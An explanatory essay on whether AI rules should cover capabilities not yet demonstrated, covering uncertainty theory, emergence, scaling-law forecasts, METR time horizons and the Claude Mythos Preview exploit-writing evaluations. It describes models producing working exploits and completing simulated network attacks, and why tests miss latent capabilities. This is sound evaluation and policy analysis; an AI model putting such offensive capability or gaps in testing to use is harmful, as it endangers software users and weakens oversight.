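# Should AI Regulation Cover Capabilities That Have Not Yet Been Demonstrated?

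## What is the difference between a predictable and an unpredictable systemic risk?

General-purpose AI models can do many tasks, such as writing text, producing images and operating other software, and companies can build them into many products. The European Union and some US states now place legal duties on the developers of the most advanced models, and many developers have published their own safety rules. Most of these laws and rules are based on capabilities that a model has already shown or that somebody has listed in advance as dangerous. People disagree about whether the laws and rules should also cover capabilities that have not appeared, partly because they mean different things when they call a risk unpredictable.

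A systemic risk is, roughly, a risk to a whole system and not just to one part of it. It is predictable when somebody can describe the harmful event beforehand and estimate how likely it is. A risk can be unpredictable because nobody has a basis for estimating the odds or, worse, because nobody has thought of the event.

### What a model can do and what it tends to do

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes how developers make a general-purpose model. In pre-training, they run large amounts of text, images or audio through a network of simple numerical units, and an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections between the units whenever the output is wrong. In post-training, they refine the model, for instance by rewarding good answers. They may then connect it to a web browser or to a tool that runs code. Developers have to find out afterwards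 what the model can do, because no one writes out its abilities line by line, as a programmer does with ordinary software.

A capability is something a model can do, whether or not it tends to do it. Bengio and colleagues treat the tendency separately, as alignment, which they define as an AI system's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms. The distinction matters because a model that behaves well in ordinary use may still have a capability that a determined criminal could draw out.

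They also define capabilities as what a system can do "in specific conditions". The conditions matter because a model that fails a task in one minute may manage it with an hour of computing time or better tools, so a test result holds for the conditions of the test.

### Systemic risk in finance and in AI rules

The term "systemic risk" comes from finance. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) uses the definition from the Bank for International Settlements, an institution that serves central banks: a risk that damage to all or part of the financial system will disrupt financial services and seriously harm the wider economy. The bank runs of the 1930s are the classic case. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2025) describes how the failure of local banks set off further failures across the system.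 Because the danger lay in the links between banks, an inspector who checked each bank on its own could have missed it.

Under the EU AI Act's definition, which *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) reproduces, a systemic risk has to be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. Hacker and colleagues object that this contradicts decades of research on finance, which focuses on how the parts of a system interact. A less advanced model that thousands of employers and lenders use could spread a bias just as widely as a more advanced one. Bengio and colleagues use the term for risks that result from the widespread use of AI across society, such as disruption to the labour market, and they caution that their usage differs from the EU's.

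The objection seems right about the history of the word. But the EU's meaning is the relevant one for a dispute about capabilities, because it makes a developer's duties depend on what the model can do. The older meaning is still a useful reminder that surprises can also come from how a model is connected to other systems, even when everyone understands the model itself.

### Known odds, unknown odds and events that nobody has conceived

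The standard distinction comes from the economist Frank Knight, whose *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921) reserved the word "risk" for cases where the odds are measurable and "uncertainty" for cases where they are not. Sometimes we can calculate the odds, as with a fair die, but more often we have to estimate them by counting past cases. An insurer with records of many buildings can estimate how many will burn down, though not which ones. Knight also gives the example of champagne makers, who treat burst bottles as a cost of production, like labour, because the share that bursts is nearly constant.

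People face uncertainty when there is no group of similar cases to count. Knight thought this was normal in business, where most decisions are too unlike one another to tabulate. People still form estimates and act on them, but they have no record of frequencies to check them against.

The risks from a new AI model are usually closer to the unpredictable kind. In 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, several companies released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The companies could name the harm, but they had nothing like an insurer's record of past losses from which to estimate its probability.

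There is a harder case, which Knight mentioned only "for completeness": occurrences "so revolutionary and unexpected by any one" that failing to anticipate them hardly counts as an error of judgment. The philosophers Steele and Stefánsson, in *Beyond Uncertainty* (2021), call the underlying condition limited awareness, and illustrate it with a conservationist who wants to get rid of prickly pear, an invasive cactus in Australia. She can release a moth that may eat the cactus, or go on pulling the plants up by hand. She considers two possibilities, that the moth will eat the cactus and that it won't. What she leaves out is that the moth might eat native plants and become a pest itself. Perfect odds on her two possibilities would not have helped her, because the trouble was a missing entry on the list. (In the real episode, in the 1920s, the moth did its job. Some other introductions of the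 kind went badly.)

Policy writers have several names for this condition. *The policy landscape and challenges of disaster risk financing* reports a scheme by the scholar Andrew Stirling that sorts situations by how much people know about the possible outcomes and how much they know about the likelihoods. His scheme treats "ignorance" as distinct from uncertainty. Fry (2025), in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, prefers "unknown unknowns" and argues that it makes no sense to speak of risks for some AI systems, since neither the harms nor their probabilities are known. That may be true of some systems, but Fry's example, an agent called ChaosGPT, fits uncertainty better. A developer used the language model GPT-4 to run it with the aim of destroying humanity, so the intended harm was known even if its likelihood was not.

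Someone who cannot conceive of an event can still expect that something of the sort will turn up. Schipper (2024), in *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility*, works out what such an expectation could look like. A decision maker draws objects one at a time from a source whose contents she doesn't know. She can't give a probability to any particular new object, having no idea of it, but she can give one to the next object being new. Under one standard rule, after T draws of which K brought something new, that probability is

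(αK + θ) / (T + θ)

Here θ reflects how strongly she expected novelty at the start, and α reflects how much past novelties lead her to expect more; it is at least 0 and less than 1. Suppose four of the first ten draws brought something new and θ is 1. The chance that the next draw is also new is 3 in 11, or about 27 per cent, if α is 0.5, and 1 in 11, or about 9 per cent, if α is 0.

So the answer depends heavily on a number that expresses the decision maker's own beliefs. The rule also assumes that each draw happens in much the same way, but AI developers keep changing their methods. Bengio and colleagues report that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing power at the time of use, and less from size alone. The probability that something new will appear also doesn't indicate whether it will be dangerous. Schipper's result makes it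 reasonable to plan for surprises, but it doesn't supply the insurer's table either.

### Two meanings of "emergence"

People often account for surprises in AI by saying that capabilities "emerge", and the word has two meanings that are easy to run together.

In the study of complex systems, an emergent property is one that a whole has but its parts lack. Daria Kim's *What Is Emerging in Artificial Intelligence Systems?* (Max Planck Law, 2024) gives the example of a house, which provides shelter although none of its bricks does so alone. Kim argues that a neural network's ability to make predictions is emergent only in the weak sense, meaning that the interactions of the parts fully explain it. An emergent property need not be surprising, since builders know that a house will keep the rain off. By this definition, practically everything a network does is emergent, including the routine things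 its developers wanted.

AI researchers usually use "emergent capability" in a narrower sense, for a capability that appears as models grow or improve, even though training did not specifically aim for it and smaller models showed little sign of it. Bengio and colleagues define emergent capabilities as hard to predict even with full information about the training. Researchers dispute how often this happens. The Centre for Future Generations, in *AI governance challenges part 1 unexpected capabilities*, notes that researchers' knowledge of the effects of scaling rests largely on observation, not theory.

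Kim also stresses that a network's computation is deterministic, meaning the same inputs under the same conditions give the same output. This usefully counters talk of machines acquiring minds of their own, but it offers regulators little reassurance, because a process can be deterministic even when nobody can learn the result without running it.

### Four kinds of capability

Sorting capabilities by what people know about them is more useful to a regulator. A hypothetical case can illustrate all four kinds. A company has developed a model to help programmers, and its safety team is worried about attacks on banks.

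A demonstrated capability is one that a test or real use has shown, such as when a model finds a security flaw in a short program during a test.

A latent capability is one that an existing model has but that no test or use has yet brought out. For example, a model that was tested for five minutes without tools could find a flaw in a bank's payment system if it had a whole day and a tool for running code, but nobody has tried this. The Centre for Future Generations argues that developers don't know which latent skills their models have until users bring them out. Its evidence in that passage is rather weak, because it consists of nonsense replies that two researchers got by asking ChatGPT to repeat odd terms, which show a malfunction rather than a skill. But the general point holds without that evidence, because every test is limited by time, tools and the testers' ingenuity.

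The team's risk document also describes a model that breaks into one bank and then spreads to all the others without human help. No model in the story is known to be able to do this, but the capability is foreseen because someone has named it as possible.

Two years later the model's successor turns out to be able to work out passwords from the sound of typing on recorded calls. The team had thought about code and never about sound. This is an unforeseen capability, of a kind that nobody responsible for the risk assessment had named. (One can only give an example from outside the story. If the team had written it down, it would have been foreseen.)

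A risk can therefore be unforeseen by some people and not by others. An academic may have described the trick with the typing years before. Steele and Stefánsson give a historical parallel. Scientists had discovered in the 19th century that human activity could warm the climate. The people who built Iceland's first hydropower plant in 1904 could have used imported coal instead. Their choice now looks right, and limiting warming is one of the best reasons for it, but they did not know that reason.

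A capability can also change category even when the model doesn't. A longer test can turn a latent capability into a demonstrated one, and an afternoon with an outside expert can make an unforeseen capability foreseen. The categories can also overlap. The company's present model might already be able to decode the typing, which would make that capability both latent and unforeseen, and the team could test everything on its list for a year without finding it.

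### Unpredictable in what respect?

"Unpredictable" may refer to the kind of capability, its date, its size or its effect on society, and it is possible to predict one of these without being able to predict the others. The safety team has predicted the kind of attack that spreads from bank to bank, but has no idea whether a model will be capable of it next year or in ten years. The team may also know the release date of the next model and be confident that the model will find more flaws, without knowing whether it will find a tenth more or ten times as many.

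Whether a capability was predictable is a separate question from what effects it has. Suppose that testers have measured exactly how well a model screens loan applications. If only one bank uses it, a rejected applicant can try another, but if nearly every bank uses it, the same mistake shuts the same person out everywhere, even though the capability was predictable. Hacker and colleagues describe errors spreading in this way across hiring, lending and content moderation. Conversely, an unexpected ability to work out passwords from typing would do little damage if the banks had already stopped using passwords.

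A law that requires developers to search for, report or guard against dangerous capabilities has to specify which capabilities it covers. It could cover only those that someone has demonstrated. It could also extend to latent capabilities that better testing would reveal, foreseen ones that no model is known to have, or even unforeseen ones, which the people responsible cannot name when they have to comply.

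## Can new AI capabilities be predicted before they appear?

A duty to prepare for capabilities that no model has shown is much easier to meet if developers can predict them, and to some extent they can. The best-established forecasts are of a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in text it has not seen. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) describes how loss falls along a smooth curve, called a scaling law, when developers together increase the training text, the training compute and the number of parameters (the adjustable connection strengths in the network). The curve holds across several orders of magnitude, so a company can estimate the loss of a much bigger model before paying to train it.

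But most people care less about loss than about whether a model can add, write code or help somebody break into a bank, and these abilities have improved much less smoothly as models have grown. OpenAI's GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got three-digit additions right less than 1 per cent of the time. The 13-billion-parameter model got 8 per cent right, and the 175-billion-parameter model got 80 per cent. DeepMind's Gopher models showed a similar pattern on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects where guessing gives 25 per cent. Those with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored under 30 per cent, and the full 280-billion-parameter model scored 60 per cent.

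Ganguli and colleagues compare predicting a model's specific capabilities and its overall loss to predicting the weather, which is harder for a given day than for a season. Loss is an average over an enormous range of text. Three-digit sums are a tiny part of that range, so performance on them can change quickly while the average hardly moves.

### Sudden jumps and the scoring of tests

The usual definition of an emergent ability comes from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), which plots eight examples from five families of models against training compute. In each example, the models did no better than chance below some threshold of compute and clearly better above it. The threshold varied between families. GPT-3 could solve a set of simple arithmetic problems at about 2 × 10²² FLOP, but Google's LaMDA needed about 10²³, five times as much.

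Experts can misjudge what a model needs to gain a new capability. In the Word in Context test, a model must judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Even the largest version of GPT-3 did no better than chance, and its developers suspected its design was at fault and suggested building a different kind of model. Google's PaLM later passed the test without that design change, using about eight times as much compute as GPT-3.

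In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that most of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose that a model with N parameters gets each token right with probability p, which rises smoothly with size:

p = exp(−(N/c)^α)

Here c and α are constants for the model family, and α is negative, so errors shrink as N grows. If an answer of L tokens counts only when every token is right, and the errors are independent, the model's score is p^L. For a task that needs 20 correct steps in a row, the score is p^20.

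| Accuracy on each step | Chance of completing all 20 |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

The left-hand column rises steadily, while the right-hand one appears to jump suddenly. A short test exaggerates this jump. At 70 per cent per step, the model completes the task about once in 1,250 attempts, so a test with a few hundred questions will probably show no successes.

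Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on GPT-3 models, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they scored answers by the number of wrong digits instead of requiring a perfect answer, performance improved smoothly with model size. When they kept the strict scoring but added many more questions, even the small models scored above chance. They also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, and found that over 92 per cent of the claimed jumps appeared under just two scoring methods, both all-or-nothing. By using similarly harsh scoring, they also produced jumps in image-processing networks, where they knew of no earlier reports of jumps.

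This removes much of the mystery, but it doesn't follow that artificial general intelligence "will be foreseeable", as Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, claimed in its account of the work. To use the smooth measure, a developer must already have thought of the task, written questions with known answers, and worked out how many steps must go right in a row. The forecast for each step must also be very accurate. If the developer predicts 95 per cent accuracy on each step and the true figure is 97, the model will complete the 20-step task 54 per cent of the time instead of the predicted 36.

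The strict score is also often the one that matters. Someone who completes 19 of the 20 steps needed to break into a bank gets nothing, so for the bank the danger arrives suddenly, even if the attacker's ability improved gradually.

Wei and colleagues had checked something similar the year before. On six BIG-Bench tasks, the loss on the correct answers improved with model size even among small models whose accuracy stayed near chance. But they could not use this to predict the size at which accuracy would rise sharply.

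Some smooth measures may also improve when a model gets no better at the task. The Brier score, which Schaeffer and colleagues used to make LaMDA's jumps disappear, depends on how much confidence a model places in each option, and lower is better. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) considers two models that answer without using the question. With four options, a model that always puts all its confidence in the same one averages 1.5, and a model that spreads its confidence evenly gets 0.75. The second score is half the first, although the second model is no better at identifying the right answer.

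Some thresholds also remain under any scoring method. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval problem that a transformer, the standard type of network behind language models, can solve at a given difficulty only if it has a minimum number of layers. The problem is rather artificial, but it is enough to show that some jumps in capability are real.

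Chance in training also makes prediction difficult in practice. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models on addition using hundreds of random seeds, which fix the chance elements of training, such as a network's starting values. They trained the models on sums of up to 35 digits and tested them on sums of 40. At many model sizes, the models fell into two groups, depending on whether they had learned a method that worked on longer sums. The two groups remained when the researchers switched to a continuous score. As model size increased, the share of models in the successful group rose gradually, but the most common result jumped.

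They found the same split in a more realistic setting. They reset the last part of Qwen2.5, a small language model from Alibaba, and retrained 80 copies on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. When MMLU made up 10 per cent of the mixture, some copies of the half-billion-parameter version scored near zero because they had not learned the multiple-choice format, while others scored 25 per cent, the level expected from guessing, or more. Every copy of a version three times the size scored at least about 25 per cent.

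A company that trains one model at each size could see either a smooth trend or a sudden jump, even with the same training method. Nobody has repeated the experiment with hundreds of the largest models because it would cost too much, and large models may well be more consistent. Still, one small model's failure is weak evidence that a skill is out of reach.

*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, asks whether an ability still counts as emergent if a finer measure shows steady progress. For a regulator, it matters more whether anyone was using that measure before the ability appeared.

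### Forecasting scores from smaller models

Developers could do without a theory of emergence if they could simply extrapolate test scores. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, went back to 46 tasks from an earlier study to see how often this works. The formula they looked for was

y = a·exp(c·x) + b

where y is the score on the task, x is the model's perplexity (the exponential of its loss, so lower is better) and a, b and c are constants fitted to the smaller models. The scores followed it closely on 18 of the 46 tasks, or 39 per cent. On the others they got worse with scale, rose and fell, jumped, bounced around or showed no trend.

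Small changes in the set-up also mattered. Two groups trained models on the same text and tested them on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge. Scores went up and down in one group's experiments but followed a clean trend in the other's. The groups differed in details such as how many answers the model had to choose from. Lourie and colleagues acknowledge that better techniques may fix much of this, as they did for neural network training, which used to be notoriously unreliable.

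*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces the fixed formula of a conventional scaling curve with a neural network trained on the past scores and losses of publicly available models. Its predictions on 66 tasks had an average error of 1.99 per cent, against 3.56 per cent for a conventional curve, and the method also worked on families of models it had not seen. That is impressive for predicting how a model will do on an existing test. But the method needs early results to extrapolate from. Its average error could also be low even if a few predictions were badly wrong, and a regulator would worry most about those.

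Another approach compares models by perplexity alone. According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), models with the same perplexity have the same capabilities, even when those capabilities are hard to predict. The first model to reach a given perplexity would therefore be a guide to later ones, such as a competitor's model or a cheaper successor. This approach does not help predict the first model's capabilities, and that model is usually the one people are worried about.

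The link between perplexity and general capability may also be weakening. In late 2026 OpenAI's perplexity figures broke from their earlier trend while two indices of general capability did not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that researchers at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tentatively suggest that models differ in how well they use multiple output tokens. If so, two models that predict text equally well may differ in how much they gain from writing out long reasoning.

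A developer might instead look for early signs of a capability by fine-tuning a small model, which means training it further on a narrower set of examples. But a small model can show the opposite of what a larger one would. In one set of results that Wei and colleagues collected, fine-tuning on written instructions made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at new tasks, and helped only at around 100 billion. Other researchers soon got the benefit from smaller models of a different design, so the size threshold changed too.

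### Gains that need no larger model

These forecasts are mostly based on a model's size or its loss after pre-training. However, the *International AI Safety Report* noted that recent improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from using more computing power when the model is run.

The 20-step task shows how large such gains can be. A model that gets 90 per cent of steps right completes the task 12 per cent of the time. If the same model has a tool that catches every error, such as a program that runs its code, it can try each failed step once more. If the second try is as good as the first, only one step in a hundred stays wrong, and the model completes the task 82 per cent of the time without any change to the model itself. Similarly, a model that solves a problem on 5 per cent of attempts has a 92 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 50 attempts, which is good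 enough for anyone who can recognise a right answer.

In practice, a model that misunderstands a step will often misunderstand it again. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. Trying again would have helped only with the rest.

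New ways of using a model can also bring out latent capabilities. In chain-of-thought prompting, the user has the model write out intermediate steps before answering. Wei and colleagues report that this beat ordinary prompting only in models trained with around 10²³ FLOP or more. Forecasts of such a model's scores on mathematical word problems would have been too low if they were made before the technique was developed, even with a good scaling law.

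Post-training gives a hint about where to expect progress. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, works best when a computer can check the answer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, credits reinforcement learning with the gains in coding and mathematics. It is harder to apply to tasks such as choosing a research direction, where success is ill-defined or takes a long time to confirm. So it seems reasonable to expect earlier progress in dangerous skills that have a clear test of success, such as finding a working software exploit.

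### How forecasts have turned out

The best-known trend in AI capabilities is in METR's "time horizon". METR estimates how long a human expert would need for each of a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and then fits a curve to a model's successes and failures. The 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which the model's predicted success rate is 50 per cent. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a human expert two hours, though the model may finish them much faster.

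METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026 and based on 228 tasks, estimated that AI models' time horizons had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023, and every 89 days since 2024. Forecasts depend heavily on which period is used. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had a horizon of 320 minutes. A year of growth from there would give 19 hours at the slowest rate, 37 at the middle one and 92 at the fastest.

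*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that METR's November 2026 update found recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, could complete tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of task that models could complete was doubling around every 3.6 months. If a working week is 40 hours, the middle extrapolation was close. METR had added much longer and more open-ended tasks in the meantime, so the match may be partly luck.

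Individual forecasters who follow this measure closely have both overestimated and underestimated progress. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) revisited arguments for very fast progress that he had found reasonably compelling. Those arguments might have implied a horizon of eight hours by August 2025, but METR's estimate for GPT-5, released that month, was a little over two hours. Progress had been somewhat faster than in earlier years, but without very large jumps.

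Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had the opposite experience. In January 2026 her median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours, and she gave a one in five chance of more than about 40. Within weeks METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 was already at about 12 hours, with a range of 5 to 66. In a post on Planned Obsolescence she called her forecast much too conservative and guessed that the figure would pass 100 hours by December. The working week that Faisal reports is at the upper end of her original range and well below her revised guess.

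Estimates of how fast AI time horizons are growing are more reliable than estimates of the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis allowing for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. In January, METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. By May, it warned that any figure above 16 hours was unreliable.

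A model can therefore be on trend without anybody knowing how capable it is. In June 2026 METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before release. The results were consistent with a roughly on-trend advance, but the tasks were too easy to put an upper limit on what the model could do. In the November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are becoming harder to measure.

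The trend could also change speed, especially if AI systems do more of the work of improving AI. METR looked for this in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution probably explained most of the acceleration. Forecasts based on the older rate would now predict new capabilities too late. Outsiders cannot check METR's findings well, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

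Another objection is that the tasks are unlike real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations of METR's measure with figures OpenAI and Google had published about AI's performance inside their companies. For tasks that a model completes 80 per cent of the time, the extrapolated task length was 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six leading models met the standard that the research group Epoch AI expects of its employees. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America.

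This is a good reason not to treat the time horizon as a forecast of AI's economic effects. It is less reassuring about misuse, because an attacker who needs only one working exploit can tolerate many failures and can clearly tell when an attempt works.

Scores on a single mathematics test can rise quickly. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of very hard problems, and in July 2025 the best model solved about 5 per cent of them. Fourteen months later GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent, according to a September 2026 report by the Chinese outlet QbitAI. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds the figure to 98 per cent. An observer in 2025 could have predicted from the general trend that the score would rise, but not the month when models would solve half the problems, let alone nearly all of them.

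A model's overall score also doesn't show which subjects it is strongest in. Epoch AI combines many tests into one capability index, which Lee splits by subject in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. It set a record of 170 in mathematics but trailed in software engineering, 164 to 167. Someone who had predicted the overall scores perfectly could still have been wrong about which model was better at software engineering.

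### What a developer can forecast

Developers can forecast the general trend with some confidence: loss will fall as they add compute, average test scores will rise, and models will complete longer tasks of the kind a computer can check. Even these forecasts have a wide margin, since METR's three doubling times imply that the time horizon will grow by a factor of between 4 and 17 in a year.

Forecasts of when a specific skill will appear are much less accurate. The safety team in the earlier example had foreseen an attack that spreads from one bank to all the others. It could break the attack into steps, test each new model on every step and track the scores. This would be well worth doing and might give some warning. But small errors in the estimates for each step, a lucky training run or better tools could make the complete attack possible several model releases earlier than expected.

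These methods cannot forecast unforeseen capabilities, such as the same team's trick with the sound of typing, because they all extrapolate from a test, and nobody writes a test for a skill they have not thought of. Schipper's rule gives the probability that something new will appear, but not what it will be. Unforeseen capabilities can also be discovered after a model has been built. Ganguli and colleagues describe how a company fine-tuned GPT-3 for AI Dungeon, a fantasy role-playing game, and players then found that the right inputs could get the model to discuss any topic.

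## What gap is left by rules keyed to demonstrated capabilities?

Since forecasts of particular capabilities are so unreliable, a regulator might prefer to wait until a test or an incident has shown a danger, and act then. This has obvious attractions. The regulator knows what the problem is, and companies don't have to guard against things that may never happen. The argument against waiting has four premises:

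1. Training can give a model dangerous capabilities that its developer did not plan.
2. A test can show that a model has a capability, but not that it lacks one.
3. Once someone has demonstrated a capability, governments and companies need time to respond.
4. Some steps, such as publishing a model's weights (its parameters), are irreversible.

If all four are true, a rule that covers only demonstrated capabilities will sometimes take effect after the step it should have prevented.

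Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues gave the first full statement of this argument in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). Their "unexpected capabilities problem" is that dangerous capabilities can arise without warning and go unnoticed, both during development and after release. They thought two other problems made this worse. Developers can't reliably stop people from misusing a model once it is available, especially in ways nobody has thought of. Models also spread, through open release, theft or imitation, to people regulators can't reach.

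They therefore wanted to regulate models that *could* have dangerous capabilities, not only models that do. At first, these would be models more advanced than any before them, which a regulator could identify by training compute. They suggested that 10²⁶ FLOP would be enough to identify such a model in 2023, but admitted their definition was too imprecise for a law.

### Claude Mythos Preview and unplanned capabilities

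The best evidence that capabilities can arrive unplanned came three years later, in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that was unusually good at breaking into software. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company tested it. In one experiment, Anthropic gave the model security flaws in the Firefox browser and asked for exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to take control of a computer. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits, while Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, had produced two in several hundred attempts. Engineers with no security training asked Mythos Preview for an exploit in the evening and had a working one the next morning.

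Carlini and colleagues write that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model to do this. They attribute it to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working without supervision. Anthropic did want a model that could find and repair faulty code, and exploiting faulty code takes much of the same skill. A capability can therefore be fairly easy to foresee even if the developer didn't plan for it.

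Many people had foreseen this. Anderljung and colleagues had listed "unprecedented offensive cyber capabilities" among their four examples of dangerous capabilities, and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had tested models for hacking skills since 2023. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that two years earlier the best models could barely complete beginner-level tasks. No model completed an expert-level task before April 2025, but Mythos Preview completed such tasks 73 per cent of the time.

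AISI also tested the model on a simulated attack on a company's network, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. So a moderate gain in average steps raised the number of complete attacks from zero to three, much as small gains per step did in the earlier example of a 20-step task. The simulated network had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty, so AISI could not tell whether the model would succeed against a well-defended target.

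People had not foreseen when the jump would come or how large it would be. In March Anthropic had written that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. Outsiders could not know how soon that would stop being true of the company's best model, although Anthropic's staff had been using an early version of Mythos Preview since 24 February. AISI had a trend line, but it helped only up to a point. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both "substantially exceeded" the trend the institute had estimated in February.

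Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected companies and other organisations that maintain important software. According to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026), Anthropic would not release the model publicly until it had safeguards for the most dangerous capabilities. But a footnote in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) says this decision "does not stem from" the requirements of the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's published safety framework. Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability* adds that Anthropic briefed the US government, although it had no binding duty to do so.

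This makes Mythos Preview an odd example for the argument. Experts had named the capability years before and tests had demonstrated it, yet the company was still free to decide whether to hold the model back. An ordinary rule about hacking would have been enough, without a rule about unknown capabilities.

### What a failed test can rule out

AISI's work on the same model also shows how little a failed test can prove. The first version could not complete Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on a network that controls industrial equipment. It got stuck in the part of the network made up of ordinary office computers, so AISI warned that it might still be good at attacking the industrial equipment. AISI then received a newer checkpoint (a later snapshot of the same model), which completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts.

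The newer checkpoint may have had skills that the older one lacked, so we can't conclude that the capability was latent all along. But both were called Claude Mythos Preview, so a regulator's record of the first result under that name would have been wrong within weeks.

Testers can also be unlucky. A model that succeeds once in ten attempts on average will fail ten times in a row 35 per cent of the time. Carlini and colleagues ran Mythos Preview about a thousand times on OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, for under $20,000 in total. One run found a flaw that had been there for 27 years. If only one run in a thousand finds such a flaw, a tester who stops after ten runs has a 1 per cent chance of finding it, while an attacker who pays for a thousand has a 63 per cent chance. To be 95 per cent confident that the success rate is below one in a thousand, the tester would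 need about 3,000 failures in a row. At the same price per run, those attempts would cost up to $60,000 for one target.

Test results also depend on how much computing power a model is allowed. To compare models over time, AISI allows each one 2.5 million tokens per task, which it acknowledges understates what they can do. In the simulated attacks it allows 100 million, and Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached that limit. The tests may also be too easy to find a model's upper limit. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra have beaten the hardest simulated network AISI had built.

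One could reply that no test can prove a negative. Drug trials can't show that a medicine has no rare side effects, and regulators approve medicines anyway. This reply seems right to me, but incomplete.

If a model with good tools and a large budget completes only two of 32 steps, an attacker is very unlikely to get it through all of them next week. A failed test is useful evidence only when the model falls far short of success. It provides no evidence about skills that nobody has written a test for, and Anderljung and colleagues thought it nearly impossible to test for everything a general-purpose model might do.

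### How far capabilities move during a delay

Suppose that a test does reveal a dangerous capability. Legislators then have to agree on a rule, and companies have to comply with it, while models go on improving. If a measure of capability doubles every d months, a delay of t months multiplies it by

2^(t/d)

The obvious measure is a model's time horizon on hacking tasks. AISI estimated in November 2025 that this horizon was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 that it was doubling every 4.7 months. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports an estimate of 5.7 months from Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm. METR's broader trend is faster, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

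| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in 6 months | In 12 months | In 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, November 2025 | 8 months | 1.7× | 2.8× | 8× |
| Lyptus Research, since 2024 | 5.7 months | 2.1× | 4.3× | 19× |
| AISI, February 2026 | 4.7 months | 2.4× | 5.9× | 34× |
| METR, November 2026 | 3.6 months | 3.2× | 10× | 102× |

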